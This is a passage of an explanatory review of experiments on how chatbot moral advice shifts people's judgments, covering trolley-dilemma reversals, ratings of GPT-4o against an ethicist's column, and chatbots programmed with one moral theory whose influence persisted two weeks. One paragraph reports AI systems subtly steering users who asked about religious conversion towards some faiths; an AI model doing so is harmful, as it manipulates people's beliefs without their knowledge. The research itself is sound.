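Participants conformed more to the AI that gave reasons than to the one that didn't (d = 0.80). Conformity did not differ significantly between the AI with reasons and the human majority. In interviews, people who had heard answers without reasons called the AI a "soulless machine" or guessed that its training was unfinished. One participant who had heard reasons admitted that there was "something of a hint" in them but insisted that the decision was entirely their own.

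This may not contradict the footbridge result, because reasons may matter most when the verdict alone would make people dismiss the adviser. Each participant in the footbridge experiment read one recommendation about a case on which people disagree. Participants in the Russian experiment heard a long series of answers, most of them chosen to sound wrong, and without reasons the obvious conclusion was that the machine was broken.

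The finding is also less certain than its size suggests. Each group had only about 40 people. Venerina and colleagues describe their conformity index as distance from the control group's answers, with a lower score meaning more conformity. But the AI was supposed to contradict those answers, so by that definition a low score would mean that people had resisted the AI. They presumably measured distance from the AI's scripted answers instead, though the paper doesn't make this clear.

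### Arguing against a judgment already made

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) tested people who, unlike the participants in the footbridge experiment, had committed to an answer before they read the advice. In Japan, 56 students aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 rated the sacrifice in both trolley cases from 1 (definitely inappropriate) to 6 (definitely appropriate). At first, 65% approved of the switch and 27% of the push.

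An experimenter then reminded each participant of their answer and played a video of ChatGPT writing a case against it from five perspectives. GPT-4o had produced the texts in autumn 2024, and everyone who needed a given counterargument saw the same text. Participants read the text aloud and rated the case again. Any move across the middle of the scale counted as a reversal, even one from "somewhat appropriate" to "somewhat inappropriate".

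| Case | Reversed, younger adults | Reversed, older adults | Reversed, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 23.21% | 39.19% | 32.31% |
| Footbridge | 32.14% | 40.54% | 36.92% |

The difference between the two cases was not significant, although Tamura and colleagues had expected people to hold their view of the footbridge case more firmly. The age difference is also uncertain. Across both cases, older people reversed their judgments more often than students, but not significantly (p = 0.08), and their ratings moved further on the switch but not on the footbridge. A lack of confidence can't explain the larger movement, because older people had been more confident in their first answers than the students were.

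Among the older participants, those who reversed on the footbridge had lower scores on nine of ten cognitive tests. The raw scores could partly reflect age, since a person of 83 is usually slower than one of 65. But an IQ score adjusted for age also predicted reversal on the footbridge in the whole sample. Tamura and colleagues suggest that some people used the counterargument to save mental effort, though they acknowledge that unfamiliarity with the technology could have had a similar effect.

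Neither general trust in AI nor prior use of a language model predicted who reversed. The evidence on prior use is weak. 84% of the students in the sample had used a language model, compared with 12% of the older people, which makes experience hard to separate from age. For the switch, the estimates are compatible with anything from prior use cutting the odds of reversal by more than half to quadrupling them.

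Difficulty was a better predictor of reversal. In both cases, people who had found the dilemma hard were more likely to reverse their judgment, and on the switch, so were people who had been unsure of their answer. The escape explanation predicts this, because people have more reason to escape a hard dilemma. But we would also expect it if people treat advice as a hint, since a hint is more useful to someone who doesn't know the answer.

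### What the missing comparison group would show

Everyone in the Japanese experiment received a counterargument, so it is unclear how many of the reversals the counterargument caused. People also change their moral judgments without hearing one. Rehren (2020) repeatedly asked people about sacrificial dilemmas and other moral questions, and found that changing their minds in light of reasons could not easily explain the shifts in their answers. If 10% of participants would have crossed the midpoint anyway, the counterargument would account for about 22 of the 32 percentage points in the switch dilemma.

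The drift within one session may be smaller than that. Teng and colleagues found no average change after neutral conversations, but individuals could still have crossed the midpoint in both directions. A German experiment with 358 participants, reported in *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), allows a rough comparison. Some participants received advice that agreed with the choice they had just made, and in everyday dilemmas an estimated 3% to 7% of them switched anyway. Agreement probably discourages switching, so the rate without any advice could be higher.

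In the trolley cases in Wolff's experiment, about 13% of people who read opposing advice reversed their answer on the switch and 11% on the footbridge, far fewer than in the Japanese experiment. On the footbridge, ten of the 31 people who had chosen to push changed their answer after reading advice against it, compared with five of the 103 who had refused and then read advice to push. Wolff's advice was two sentences long, whereas Tamura and colleagues presented arguments from five perspectives, and the longer arguments may have persuaded more people. But the Japanese participants also read the text aloud in front of the experimenter who had just reminded them of their answer, and some may have taken that as a sign that they had got it wrong. Tamura and colleagues told them afterwards that there were no correct answers and that the AI had not found them mistaken.

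### Two different questions

The 2023 footbridge experiment varied whether the advice included reasons, so it can show how much reasons add to the effect of a verdict alone. In the Japanese experiment, the advice always included reasons and always opposed the participant's stated judgment. It can suggest how often people abandon a judgment under those conditions, but not whether the reasons made them do it, because a chatbot that said only "I disagree" might have had much the same effect.

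The numbers from the two designs are nevertheless easier to compare than they look. Suppose 27 of 100 people accept the push at first, and each person then reads an argument against their own judgment. If 30 of the 73 who rejected the push come to accept it, and 7 of the 27 who accepted it come to reject it, there are 37 reversals. If all 100 had instead read the argument in favour, 57 would have ended up accepting the push. If all had read the argument against, 20 would have. The gap is 37 points, which equals the number of reversals. The two would be equal whatever the initial split, as long as nobody changes their mind spontaneously or after reading advice they already agree with.

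On those assumptions, the reversals in the Japanese experiment correspond to a footbridge gap of about 37 points, not far from the 43 points that ChatGPT's reasoned advice produced in May 2023. They are much harder to reconcile with Ikeda's experiment, also in Japan, in which Ikeda detected no effect of advice on the footbridge. The participants' ages and the longer arguments could explain part of the conflict. So could spontaneous reversals, which add to a count of people who changed their answer but largely cancel out when researchers compare two groups given opposite advice.

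*Reasons probably won't change your mind* (Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues, 2018) tested how people respond to ordinary moral reasons, without any AI. Participants made a decision and then read reasons for the option they had chosen, for the option they had rejected, or for both. Adding two groups to this design, one that a chatbot contradicts without giving reasons and one that simply answers again, would let researchers measure separately how many people change their minds on their own, how many yield to disagreement, and how many need an argument.

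## AI moral explanations rated against an ethicist's

Several research teams have asked people to rate moral explanations from language models against explanations by humans. In the best-known comparison, Americans rated advice from GPT-4o slightly above advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University who writes an ethics column for The New York Times. People who think a chatbot gives good moral advice have a reason to ask it again. But their ratings are poor evidence that the advice is right, or that they would follow it, since people can admire a moral argument without changing their own judgment.

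### GPT-4o and the columnist

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) first had 501 US adults rate moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, and by other participants, an easier comparison than with an ethicist. The raters considered the model's explanations more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, and they agreed with its judgments more often. The differences were small, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. A model that writes fluently also has an advantage because survey participants have little reason to polish a paragraph that nobody will publish.

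In his column, "The Ethicist", Appiah answers readers' letters about their moral problems. For a more demanding comparison, Dillion and colleagues had 900 people rate his advice and GPT-4o's on 50 of these dilemmas. On average, the raters found GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. Ratings of nuance did not differ significantly.

GPT-4o's lead on four qualities is closer to one finding than to four, because people who like an answer tend to rate it higher on everything. The ratings did not differ significantly on nuance, where one might expect a philosopher to win. This suggests that raters weren't giving the answer they preferred a higher mark on every question, though it doesn't show that the two answers were equally nuanced.

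The raters did not know that an AI had written some of the advice, though participants in both studies could often identify the AI's texts. Dillion and colleagues therefore say that the models passed a comparative moral Turing test. A machine passes an ordinary Turing test if judges can't tell its answers from a person's. It could fail a moral version of that test by sounding better than people do. It passes the comparative version if judges find its answers at least as moral as the human ones, even if they recognise which answers are the machine's.

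GPT-4o may also have had an unfair advantage. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out that some of the columns appeared before the model's training cutoff. It may have learned from Appiah's published answers to the same letters it was answering.

### GPT-4 and the philosophy students

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 286 US adults ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or was not wrong. In each pair, one passage was by GPT-4 and the other by an undergraduate in an introductory philosophy course. Some of the acts did serious harm, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, while others only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers chose the best answers from 68 students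 but used the first answer GPT-4 gave.

Participants compared the passages on ten qualities, each time choosing one passage or stating no preference. A participant who always chose GPT-4's passage would score 10, and one who chose the two sources equally often would score zero. The average score for agreement was 2.10 in GPT-4's favour, which would mean participants chose its passage in about six pairs out of ten if nobody had used the "no preference" option. GPT-4's lead was largest for intelligence (2.96) and smaller for trustworthiness (1.54) and virtue (1.17). The two sources' ratings did not differ significantly for compassion, emotion or bias.

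Aharoni and colleagues describe the overall effect as large (r = 0.64), although the preference for GPT-4 was only about six to four. They calculated r by dividing a z-value by the square root of the number of participants (10.88 / √286), so it depends mostly on how consistently participants leaned towards GPT-4 and less on how far each of them leaned. If nearly everyone preferred GPT-4 in six pairs out of ten, r would be large even though the students won the other four.

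After the ratings, the researchers asked participants who they thought had written the passages. Only seven of the 286 suggested an AI, so prejudice against machines can't have affected the ratings much. Once told that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair, participants identified the right one about 71% of the time, and 80% of them were right in more than half the pairs.

The acts in this experiment were easy to judge. Both the student and GPT-4 condemned an armed robbery, for example. The student wrote that the robber's "intentions were wrong from the beginning", while GPT-4 cited the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy". Raters preferred GPT-4's explanations by a wider margin on harmful acts like this one than on breaches of convention. The experiment is therefore better evidence that GPT-4 could give appealing reasons for an obvious verdict than that it could reach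 a good verdict in a hard case.

### New dilemmas and three groups of raters

The letters to "The Ethicist" are harder cases. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice? (2023)*, by researchers at the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, compared Appiah's advice with GPT-4's on 20 letters and found no significant difference in how valuable people considered it. The researchers avoided the problem of overlapping training data by using letters that the newspaper had printed after GPT-4's release. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a model for its style, so that raters would be less likely to choose on style alone. Meincke and colleagues published the comparison in 2026 as the pilot for a larger experiment.

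The raters were 100 people recruited online, 69 MBA students and 17 ethics experts, who were academics and clergy. None of them knew who had written the advice. Some rated single answers for usefulness on a scale of 1 to 7, and GPT-4's averaged 0.11 points higher than Appiah's. The uncertainty range runs from 0.26 points in Appiah's favour to 0.48 in GPT-4's, so any advantage for Appiah was probably no more than about a quarter of a point.

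Other raters saw both answers to a letter and chose GPT-4's as the more useful 57% of the time, significantly more than half. This is compatible with the null result on the seven-point scale, because people can often see a difference between two answers side by side that is too small to show up in separate ratings. If ratings follow a bell curve, a 57% preference corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.25, which is within the range consistent with the seven-point ratings, from 0.16 in Appiah's favour to 0.30 in GPT-4's.

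The online raters chose GPT-4's advice 59.6% of the time, the experts 55.5% and the MBA students 51.3%. Only the online raters' preference was significant on its own. Meincke and colleagues conclude that experts judged the model's advice to be as valuable as Appiah's, but only 11 experts made these choices, so the study could easily have missed a preference. The experts' odds of choosing GPT-4 could have been anywhere from half to three times their odds of choosing Appiah.

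### What people choose when they know the source

The pilot did not label the answers as Appiah's or GPT-4's, but people who consult a chatbot know that they are consulting one. For the main experiment, Meincke and colleagues randomly assigned 642 people to three groups, and each person considered five of the letters. The journal had accepted the researchers' plan in advance, which limited their freedom to choose a favorable analysis.

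| What participants saw | What they had to choose | Choices in favour of AI |
|---|---|---|
| The letter only | A human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT as adviser | 27.4% |
| The letter and both answers, with their sources | The more useful answer | 46.8% |
| The letter and both answers, without their sources | The more useful answer | 53.7% |

Meincke and colleagues predicted that people would become more willing to accept AI advice once they saw how good it was. The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% seems to confirm this, but they acknowledge that a change of question may explain some of it. The first group chose an adviser, while the second chose a piece of writing. Someone could find GPT-4's answer more useful and still want to take their own problem to a human.

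The second and third groups are easier to compare because both answered the same question about the same texts. Naming the sources lowered the share choosing the AI's answer by about seven percentage points. This is consistent with the small effect of naming ChatGPT as the source of advice about the trolley problem. The drop was still enough to turn a narrow majority for GPT-4 into a narrow majority for Appiah. A programming error had removed the attention checks after each letter, so careless answers may have made the effect look smaller than it was.

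On four of the 20 letters, people who had read both answers favoured the AI less often than people who had read neither. These letters were less emotional than the rest and covered topics such as moving someone's unattended beach gear or paying admission to a Confederate historical site. Appiah's replies gave clear instructions, whereas GPT-4's advice was more abstract. The pattern suggests that people may value a general discussion less when they just want to know what to do, but the researchers noticed it only afterwards, so it needs a separate test.

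### Are people rating the prose?

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, raises the main objection to these results, which is that the ratings reflect how language models write. If this is right, the moral reasoning in the models' answers might be no better than a student's.

The original experiments offer some evidence that style affected the ratings. GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters and the students' 324, even though Aharoni and colleagues had told the model to be brief. When they asked participants how the AI's passages differed from the human ones, 70% mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length. Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which could explain part, but not all, of GPT-4o's lead.

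In the Wharton pilot, GPT-4 imitated Appiah's writing and people still chose its advice 57% of the time, which suggests that style isn't the whole explanation. But a model can imitate a columnist's style and still be more fluent or reassuring than the columnist. Christian Terwiesch, one of the Wharton researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* that the appeal of a model's advice is hard to separate from its delivery, and that a persuasive adviser can also persuade people that the advice is good.

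*A moral Turing test* compared answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people with answers from two versions of GPT-3.5, davinci-002 and davinci-003. Other participants, most of them in the UK, said whether they agreed with each verdict and its justification. They agreed more with the human answers on everyday questions without moral stakes, such as when to buy a computer, and more with the AI answers on dilemmas that involve harming someone directly, such as the footbridge case.

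The researchers then had GPT-3.5 rewrite the davinci-002 answers to look human, with shorter sentences and a few spelling mistakes. A new group of participants showed no preference for the rewritten answers, even on the dilemmas about direct harm. The researchers infer that the quality of the writing had probably influenced agreement.

This interpretation has two problems. First, the instructions for the rewrite were to stay under 120 characters and avoid abstract concepts, which is hard to do without cutting reasons as well as style. Second, davinci-002 had not shown a significant advantage before the rewrite, so there may have been little preference for the rewrite to remove. The clear preference was for davinci-003, whose answers the researchers never rewrote.

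In the original answers, length, typing errors and the use of "I" affected whether people thought a human had written the text, but the researchers detected no effect of any of them on agreement. This counts against the simplest style objection, that people just agree with longer and tidier answers, but subtler features of style could still matter. A better test would rewrite Appiah's arguments in the model's style and the model's arguments in Appiah's, then check whether the ratings depended on the arguments or the style.

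Even that test would not completely separate style from the quality of the reasoning. Aharoni and colleagues note that readers use word choice to work out what a passage means, so wording affects how good the reasoning seems. An explanation whose reasons are easy to follow is also, in one ordinary sense, a better explanation. The style objection is more damaging to the claim that language models are moral experts, because a clear explanation can support a bad verdict as easily as a good one.

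### Distrust of text that seems to come from an AI

Participants in *A moral Turing test*, a study with a co-author at Google DeepMind, also guessed who had written each answer and earned five cents for each correct guess. They were right 64% of the time when davinci-002 wrote the AI answers and 71% of the time when davinci-003 did. Participants agreed less with answers they attributed to an AI, so they could favour the AI's answers overall on dilemmas about direct harm and still credit humans with the answers they liked.

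The researchers suggest that people favour their own group and treat AI as an outsider. But participants formed their own beliefs about who wrote each text, and a reader who finds an answer cold or wrongheaded may conclude that a machine wrote it. Disagreement with the answer could therefore have caused the belief about its source, rather than the other way around.

The researchers' analysis of vocabulary makes this plausible. Words about costs and benefits, such as "save" and "lives", were associated with disagreement. In the rewritten answers, similar words were also associated with guesses that an AI was the author. Someone who dislikes weighing lives against each other, and expects machines to do it, would both reject such an answer and attribute it to an AI. That expectation was wrong here, since neither GPT-3.5 model was more utilitarian than the human writers.

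The Wharton experiment avoids this problem because it randomized who saw the labels. Knowing the source did make AI advice less attractive, by a modest seven points. The correlation in *A moral Turing test* probably reflects both some real distrust and guesses about the source that followed from disagreement.

Participants in these studies also saw AI advice they hadn't asked for. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a sister has chosen to consult it knowing that it's an AI, so they may distrust it less than the average participant.

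### Popular advice can be wrong

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, objected in Scientific American to treating the average opinion of online raters as more reliable than Appiah's. A rater who reads quickly may reject an answer that Appiah reached after long thought, and may have legitimate reasons for finding it hard to accept. Expert raters would partly answer this objection, but the Wharton expert panel was too small.

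Ratings of correctness are also biased because people tend to call an answer correct when they already agree with it. Suppose 70 of 100 raters think a letter writer should forgive a debt. A model that recommends forgiveness would probably get higher ratings than a philosopher who recommends collecting the money, even if the philosopher had the better argument. Researchers could reduce this problem by recording each rater's view first and then comparing only explanations that reach the same verdict.

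The definition of a moral expert is also disputed. *Limitations of Computational Morality* points out that claims about AI improving people morally depend on something like moral expertise being possible. If it isn't, matching an ethicist's ratings can't show that a model has it. Dillion and colleagues are more careful in their title, which refers only to "perceived moral expertise".

High ratings don't show that advice changes anyone's judgment. Aharoni and colleagues asked participants which passage they agreed with more, but not what they had thought of the act beforehand. Someone who already condemned robbery could praise GPT-4's explanation without learning anything from it. How highly people rated advice didn't match how much it influenced them in Cheung's donation experiment, or when Landes and colleagues' chatbot gave useless answers before its moral advice.

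The comparison also covers only one ethicist, Appiah. Using 50 letters instead of 20 gives a more precise estimate of how he compares with a model, but doesn't show how other ethicists would compare. Meincke and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred ChatGPT's advice to that of several professional sources, including "The Ethicist", so the result probably isn't unique to him.

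Newspaper columns differ from private advice. Appiah writes for a large audience, most of whom don't have the letter writer's problem, and he may spend space on a principle that interests them. A priest or a friend can ask questions before answering and take account of what they know about the person. The raters also didn't have to live with the consequences of the advice they chose, although Meincke and colleagues told theirs to put themselves in the letter writer's shoes.

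### Who treats chatbots as moral authorities

Most Americans in these surveys were reluctant to give chatbots a moral role. Aharoni and colleagues' participants rated their willingness to ask a chatbot for moral advice at an average of 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. In an American Bible Society survey reported in Christianity Today's *AI Preachers and Teachers?* (2024), 58% of Americans did not think AI would "aid in moral reasoning", and 68% did not think it could help with their spiritual practices.

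Zheng and colleagues ran two surveys of about 350 Americans each, in March and September 2025. People who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often, even though religious people have clergy and scripture to consult and some religious leaders have warned against relying on AI. The correlations were 0.31 and 0.33, so religious practice was associated with about a tenth of the variation in how often people asked. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, income, social status and politics.

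Zheng and colleagues tested several explanations, including that people who believe in objective moral truths care less about who delivers them. Religious participants believed in such truths more strongly, but this belief didn't help predict who asked chatbots. Religious participants were also more deferential to authority and more inclined to see chatbots as humanlike, but neither trait improved the prediction once the researchers considered all the explanations together.

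The surveys supported two explanations. Religious people sought moral advice more often from non-religious sources in general, and they were more likely to see chatbots as trusted moral authorities. In the statistical model, the general habit of seeking advice accounted for about 72% of the association in the first survey and 45% in the second. Seeing chatbots as authorities accounted for a little over a fifth in each. The habit is the better supported explanation, because in the second survey religious practice no longer reliably predicted belief in chatbots' authority after adjustment for age, politics and the other background factors.

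The surveys recorded everything at one time, so they can't show that religious practice causes people to consult chatbots. Some of the pattern may come from how participants used the response scale. They reported prayer, advice from other people and advice from chatbots on the same scale, from "never" to "once a day or more", so anyone inclined to choose high numbers would appear to do all three often. Zheng and colleagues worry about the opposite error, that religious people may have under-reported consulting chatbots out of embarrassment.

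The advice these users get may leave out their religious tradition. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports that three studies by a group of universities found AI systems tend to sideline religious perspectives when people ask for guidance. The systems also subtly steered people who asked about religious conversion towards some faiths and away from others. How much this matters depends partly on whether users also ask someone else. Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that religious users generally do, but the researchers did not measure whose advice people followed when a chatbot and another adviser disagreed.

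## A two-week study of chatbots programmed with a moral theory

For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Pengzhao Lyu, Yeun Joon Kim, Yingyue Luna Luan and Jungmin Choi built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o, one that argued from deontological principles and one from utilitarian principles. Each participant discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of the chatbots. Participants' verdicts shifted towards their chatbot's theory, and more than half of the difference between the two groups remained two weeks later.

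### Twenty dilemmas, three times

In the first of two studies, 124 people recruited online answered the 20 dilemmas alone, judging whether a harmful act was appropriate in each. A week later, 60 randomly assigned participants discussed the same dilemmas with the deontological chatbot, and the other 64 discussed them with the utilitarian one. The chatbot appeared on the same page as the dilemma, and participants gave their verdict after talking to it. Two weeks later, they answered all 20 dilemmas alone again.

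The participants had 6,106 exchanges with the chatbots, or about 49 each, so they received much more advice than someone shown one screenshot about a trolley. Each chatbot also argued from one theory throughout, which ordinary chatbots don't do. The results therefore show how much a one-sided adviser can shift people's judgments in a long session. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot a single question would probably shift less.

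### Separating the two inclinations

Lyu and colleagues measured the shifts using process dissociation, which estimates utilitarian and deontological inclinations separately. In *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, Conway and Gawronski (2013) borrowed the method from memory research and applied it to moral dilemmas.

The method needs two versions of each dilemma. *Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others* describes a well-known pair. Townspeople are hiding from soldiers, and a baby is about to cry and give them away. In the incongruent version, the soldiers will murder the townspeople unless someone smothers the baby. A utilitarian judgment favours killing the baby because it saves more lives, while a deontological judgment rejects it. In the congruent version, the soldiers will only force the townspeople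 to do hard labour. Killing the baby would then do more harm than it prevents, so both theories reject it.

Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch (2020), in *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*, set out the model behind the calculation. With probability U, a person judges by the outcome, and so rejects the harm in a congruent dilemma and accepts it in an incongruent one. If the outcome doesn't settle the matter, the person rejects the harm anyway with probability D. If neither inclination takes hold, the person accepts the harm. This gives two equations:

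share rejecting harm in congruent dilemmas = U + (1 − U) × D

share rejecting harm in incongruent dilemmas = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second from the first leaves U, and dividing the second by (1 − U) gives D:

U = share rejecting in congruent dilemmas − share rejecting in incongruent dilemmas

D = share rejecting in incongruent dilemmas / (1 − U)

Suppose people reject the harm in 80% of congruent dilemmas and 50% of incongruent ones. The table shows their scores and two ways the scores could change.

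| Invented example | Reject harm, congruent | Reject harm, incongruent | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any advice | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Outcomes matter more | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Harm matters less | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.56 |

In both of the changed rows, acceptance of the harm in incongruent dilemmas has risen from 50% to 61%, so an experiment that used only ordinary sacrificial dilemmas would find the same 11-percentage-point shift in each. The rows differ in the congruent dilemmas, where people reject pointless harm slightly more often than before if only the utilitarian inclination has grown, but accept it more often if only the deontological inclination has weakened.

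There is good evidence that the two scores measure different things. Conway and Gawronski found that giving people a distracting mental task lowered only their utilitarian score (U), while encouraging empathy raised only their deontological score (D). Ludwig and colleagues cite an analysis of 40 studies in which the correlation between the scores was just 0.10. In their own experiments, D was higher and U lower when the death was a means to saving the others, and also when the agent caused it directly. These two features distinguish the footbridge dilemma from the switch dilemma.

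D is harder to interpret than U because a high D score may come from an emotional aversion to harming people or from deliberate use of a moral rule. Ludwig and colleagues caution that neither score implies a commitment to a philosophical theory.

The method also has a major weakness for an experiment on advice, because it calculates both inclinations from verdicts. A participant who agreed to whatever the chatbot recommended would score U = 0 and D = 1 with the deontological chatbot, which would presumably oppose the harm in all 20 dilemmas. With the utilitarian chatbot, the same participant would reject the harm in the ten congruent dilemmas and accept it in the ten incongruent ones, so U would be 1 and D would be undefined (zero divided by zero). Lyu and colleagues had to exclude one person from the first study and four from the second for answering in this way. A sincere convert to either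 theory would get the same scores, so the scores can show that verdicts moved in the pattern a theory predicts, but not that anyone accepted the theory.

### How much remained after two weeks

Lyu and colleagues report the scores on a standardised scale, where zero is the average across all three sessions and one unit is one standard deviation.

| Chatbot and inclination | Before | With the chatbot | Two weeks later |
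|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological chatbot, deontological inclination | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological chatbot, utilitarian inclination | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian chatbot, deontological inclination | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian chatbot, utilitarian inclination | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot raised the inclination it argued for by more than 0.8 standard deviations and had no significant effect on the other. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by d = 0.90 in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73, so about 59% of the deontological difference and 74% of the utilitarian difference remained.

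Lyu and colleagues call this "only slight decay" in their abstract. That is hard to reconcile with the deontological gap shrinking by 41% in two weeks, though the remaining gap was still a medium-sized effect by the usual convention.

The phrase fits better if each group is compared with its own starting point. By that measure, 72% of the rise in deontological inclination and 81% of the rise in utilitarian inclination remained at the follow-up. The gap between the groups in deontological inclination shrank faster because the people who had talked to the utilitarian chatbot had also become somewhat more deontological. On the utilitarian measure, using d makes the decay look larger because the scores had become more spread out, which lowers d. The difference between the average scores fell only from 0.94 to 0.77, so 82% of it remained.

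These percentages are rough. With about 60 people in each group, the follow-up values of d have a margin of error of nearly 0.4 either way.

Lyu and colleagues also conclude that the utilitarian shift was more durable than the deontological one, because only the deontological inclination fell significantly between the second and third sessions (p = 0.017, against p = 0.116 for the utilitarian inclination). This is poor evidence that the two inclinations fade at different rates, because the declines were similar, at 0.23 and 0.16 of a standard deviation. Judging by the published statistics, the difference of 0.07 has a margin of error of about 0.27.

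A single follow-up also can't show how the effects change afterward. If the deontological gap kept shrinking by the same proportion every two weeks, 35% of it would remain after four weeks and 12% after eight. But most of the loss may have come in the first few days, in which case the remaining gap could last much longer.

### From dilemmas to policies

For the second study, Lyu and colleagues analysed answers from 274 Americans. Some discussed the 20 dilemmas with the deontological chatbot, some with the utilitarian chatbot, and a control group answered them alone. Everyone then imagined that their local government was considering 11 new policies. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated how much they agreed with each policy and how likely they were to vote for it.

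The control group allows a cleaner estimate of each chatbot's immediate effect on answers to the dilemmas. The utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarian inclination (d = 0.67) and left deontological inclination roughly unchanged. The deontological chatbot raised deontological inclination (d = 0.77) but also lowered utilitarian inclination by nearly as much (d = −0.75), so its influence was less selective than the first study suggested. The drop in utilitarian inclination is partly to be expected from the formula, which calculates U as the difference between the shares of harm people reject in congruent and incongruent dilemmas. People already reject most of the harm in congruent dilemmas, so a chatbot that talks them out of harming anyone mainly raises the share they reject in incongruent ones, which reduces the difference.

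The 11 policies included a right to abortion, compulsory vaccination, compulsory organ donation after death, legal euthanasia, a ban on most private gun ownership, the death penalty, and the use of torture on terrorists. According to the researchers' analysis, the deontological chatbot lowered support for nearly all of them by raising participants' deontological inclination. This indirect effect was significant for agreement with ten of the policies and for willingness to vote for all 11. On agreement, it ranged from −0.52 points for abortion rights to −0.20 for the death penalty, the only policy where it was not significant.

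Lyu and colleagues had predicted the direction of the shift. Someone who worries about doing wrong may prefer to leave things as they are, because voting for a harmful policy feels worse than failing to vote for a helpful one. Every proposal was new, so someone with that preference would be less likely to support any of them.

A simpler possibility is that people had got used to saying no. Those who had followed the deontological chatbot had just called one act after another inappropriate, and some may have kept rejecting things when they were asked about the policies. Rewording some items would help separate the two explanations. If participants were asked whether their government should keep a policy it already had, a preference for the status quo would make them agree more, while a habit of saying no would make them agree less.

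The analysis found no indirect effect, through utilitarian inclination, of the utilitarian chatbot on people's views of any policy. Lyu and colleagues had also expected this, because people who care about consequences still disagree about what they will be, such as whether a gun ban would save lives or lead to more deaths. But the estimates are too imprecise to confirm that there was no effect. The plausible range extends to −0.42 points for the gun ban and +0.38 for the death penalty, both larger in size than several of the effects that counted as significant for the other chatbot.

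### What the mediation analysis can establish

The effects on policy views come from a mediation analysis, which tests whether a treatment (here, the chatbot) works through an intermediate step (the person's moral inclination). The analysis estimates how much the chatbot changed the inclination and how closely the inclination is associated with views on a policy among people in the same condition, then multiplies the two estimates.

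For example, the deontological chatbot raised people's deontological inclination by 0.63 standard deviations compared with the control group. The reported indirect effect on agreement with abortion rights was −0.52 points, so people whose inclination was one standard deviation higher must have rated their agreement about 0.83 points lower (0.63 × −0.83 = −0.52).

Random assignment supports only the first of these numbers. The study did not assign people a strong or weak deontological inclination, and those with a strong one may differ in other ways. For example, religious participants might tend both to reject harm in the dilemmas and to oppose abortion, while the chatbot might raise everyone's deontological score by 0.63 without changing anyone's view of abortion. Average support for abortion rights would then be the same with and without the chatbot, but within each group, people with higher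 scores would support abortion rights less because more of them are religious. Multiplying the two numbers would still give an indirect effect of −0.52, canceled out by a direct effect of +0.52.

To rule this out, we need the total effect, which is the difference in policy views between people who talked to the chatbot and people who didn't. Random assignment protects that comparison. The article's main text gives the indirect effects and leaves the full mediation results to a supplement, so its claim that the shifts carried over to policy views rests on the part of the analysis that randomisation doesn't protect.

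Even a total effect near zero on one policy would not rule out a real effect, because the groups were small. If ratings of a policy have a standard deviation of about two points, a comparison of 92 people with 97 would reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 points or more, and the largest indirect effect was 0.52. Averaging each person's ratings over all 11 policies would be a more sensitive test, since the authors predicted that the deontological chatbot would lower support for all of them.

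Lyu and colleagues stress that their chatbots may have influenced political views without ever discussing politics. But the chatbots may have come close to arguing about one of the 11 policies, which would allow the torture of terrorists. The standard set of dilemmas for process dissociation includes one about torturing a person to stop a bomb from killing several people, and the description of the method suggests that the chatbots discussed that dilemma.

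### Did people internalise the arguments?

Because the shifts lasted two weeks, Lyu and colleagues infer that participants had internalised the chatbot's arguments and weren't just going along with it. Compliance is a less likely explanation after two weeks, since the chatbot was no longer present. But participants answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have repeated a verdict because they remembered giving it.

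The study's researchers consider two weeks long enough to limit this problem, but the survey researchers Rettig and Struminskaya (2023) suggest in *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys* that it may be too short to prevent memory effects. They cite a 1990 study in which about 70% of respondents repeated their answers correctly after nine minutes and about 40% after two weeks. In their own experiment, most participants from a German survey panel could not recall answers they had given four months earlier, and Rettig and Struminskaya conclude that the risk of memory effects is low after that long.

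As a rough estimate, if participants repeated 40% of their verdicts from memory at the follow-up and went back to their original views on the rest, about 40% of the shift would have survived without anyone internalising anything. But 59% to 74% of the gap between the groups survived, so memory of this strength could account for much of that, but not all of it.

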